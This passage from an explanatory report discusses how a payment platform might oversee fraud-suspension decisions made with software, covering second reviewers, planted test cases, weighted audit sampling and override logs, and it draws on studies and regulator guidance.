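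The EDPS describes two ways to use a second reviewer. In sequential review, the second person checks the first person's decision. In parallel review, each decides without knowing the other's answer, so the first judgement can't influence the second. The timetable is a compromise between the two, because the second reviewer starts later but doesn't see the first reviewer's conclusion.

A second reading of the same record may add little. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research on searching for rare targets, in which two people tended to miss the same ones. Two careful reviewers with only the platform's first-hour record would find the same 15 wrongful suspensions and miss the same 45.

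Having a second person check every confirmed suspension would also raise the daily work from 40 hours to about 67, since there are 136 a day and each check takes 12 minutes. The platform would then need 12 reviewers instead of seven. Reserving the second review for cases with new evidence avoids most of the added work and gives the second reviewer information the first didn't have.

### Planted errors

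Airports regularly test baggage screeners by using software to insert images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Screeners find out whether they spotted the planted item, and the airport can measure their performance. The ICO's toolkit suggests a similar test, called mystery shopping, in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

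Planted cases may also help reviewers find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, where only 10% of displays contained one. When they mixed 50 extra displays with a known T into 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones.

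Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared having two people read each image with having one person read it along with many planted targets, keeping the total amount of work the same. Planting targets seemed to produce more correct detections but also more false alarms, and it did not convincingly improve readers' ability to tell targets from non-targets. The experiments were small and used letters and artificial tumours, with ordinary volunteers as readers.

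On the payment platform, planting honest shops might likewise make reviewers more willing to lift every suspension, which is another reason to plant fraudulent ones too.

Planting frauds may help more in audits of unflagged accounts, where real frauds are so rare that auditors may overlook them. Becker and colleagues' second experiment suggests that the planted frauds should resemble current ones. Last year's cases might train auditors to look for methods that thieves have abandoned.

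### Sampling for misses and logging overrides

A random audit of 200 unflagged accounts would find only about one that the software should have flagged. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unflagged accounts scored just below the cut-off and include 40 of the 60 missed frauds. If the platform takes 150 of its 200 audits from that group, it should find seven or eight frauds there. It must then weight the results, because each audited account near the cut-off represents about five accounts, while each of the 50 audited from the lower-scoring group represents 180. A single fraud among those 50 would add 180 to the estimated number of misses, so the platform would need many weeks of audits to estimate that group's misses reliably. It can't drop the group, though, because a thief who has learned to keep a low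 score will be in it.

These checks also need staff. Seven reviewers have time for only ten cases a day beyond the 200 suspensions. An eighth reviewer would raise that to 40, which could be split into, for example, 20 unflagged accounts and 20 planted ones.

The ICO also expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. Such a log is hard to interpret on its own. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The figure doesn't show whether the officers checked the recommendations or just accepted them. In Poland, advisers could override a program that sorted unemployed people into groups for different levels of support. Because some local managers discouraged or banned overrides, a low override rate wouldn't show that the program was accurate.

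The log is more informative if the platform assigns cases at random, since each reviewer should then get about the same share of honest shops. A good reviewer with 150 cases in a week should lift roughly 30% of the suspensions, and chance would rarely change that by more than seven percentage points. The platform should look more closely at someone who lifts 10% or 50%.

In its toolkit, the ICO also asks for a way to review and overturn a reviewer's earlier decisions if that reviewer turns out to be unreliable. One reviewer decides about 600 cases in a month of 20 working days, and checking them again would take 120 hours. If the platform noticed the problem after a week, rechecking would take 30 hours.
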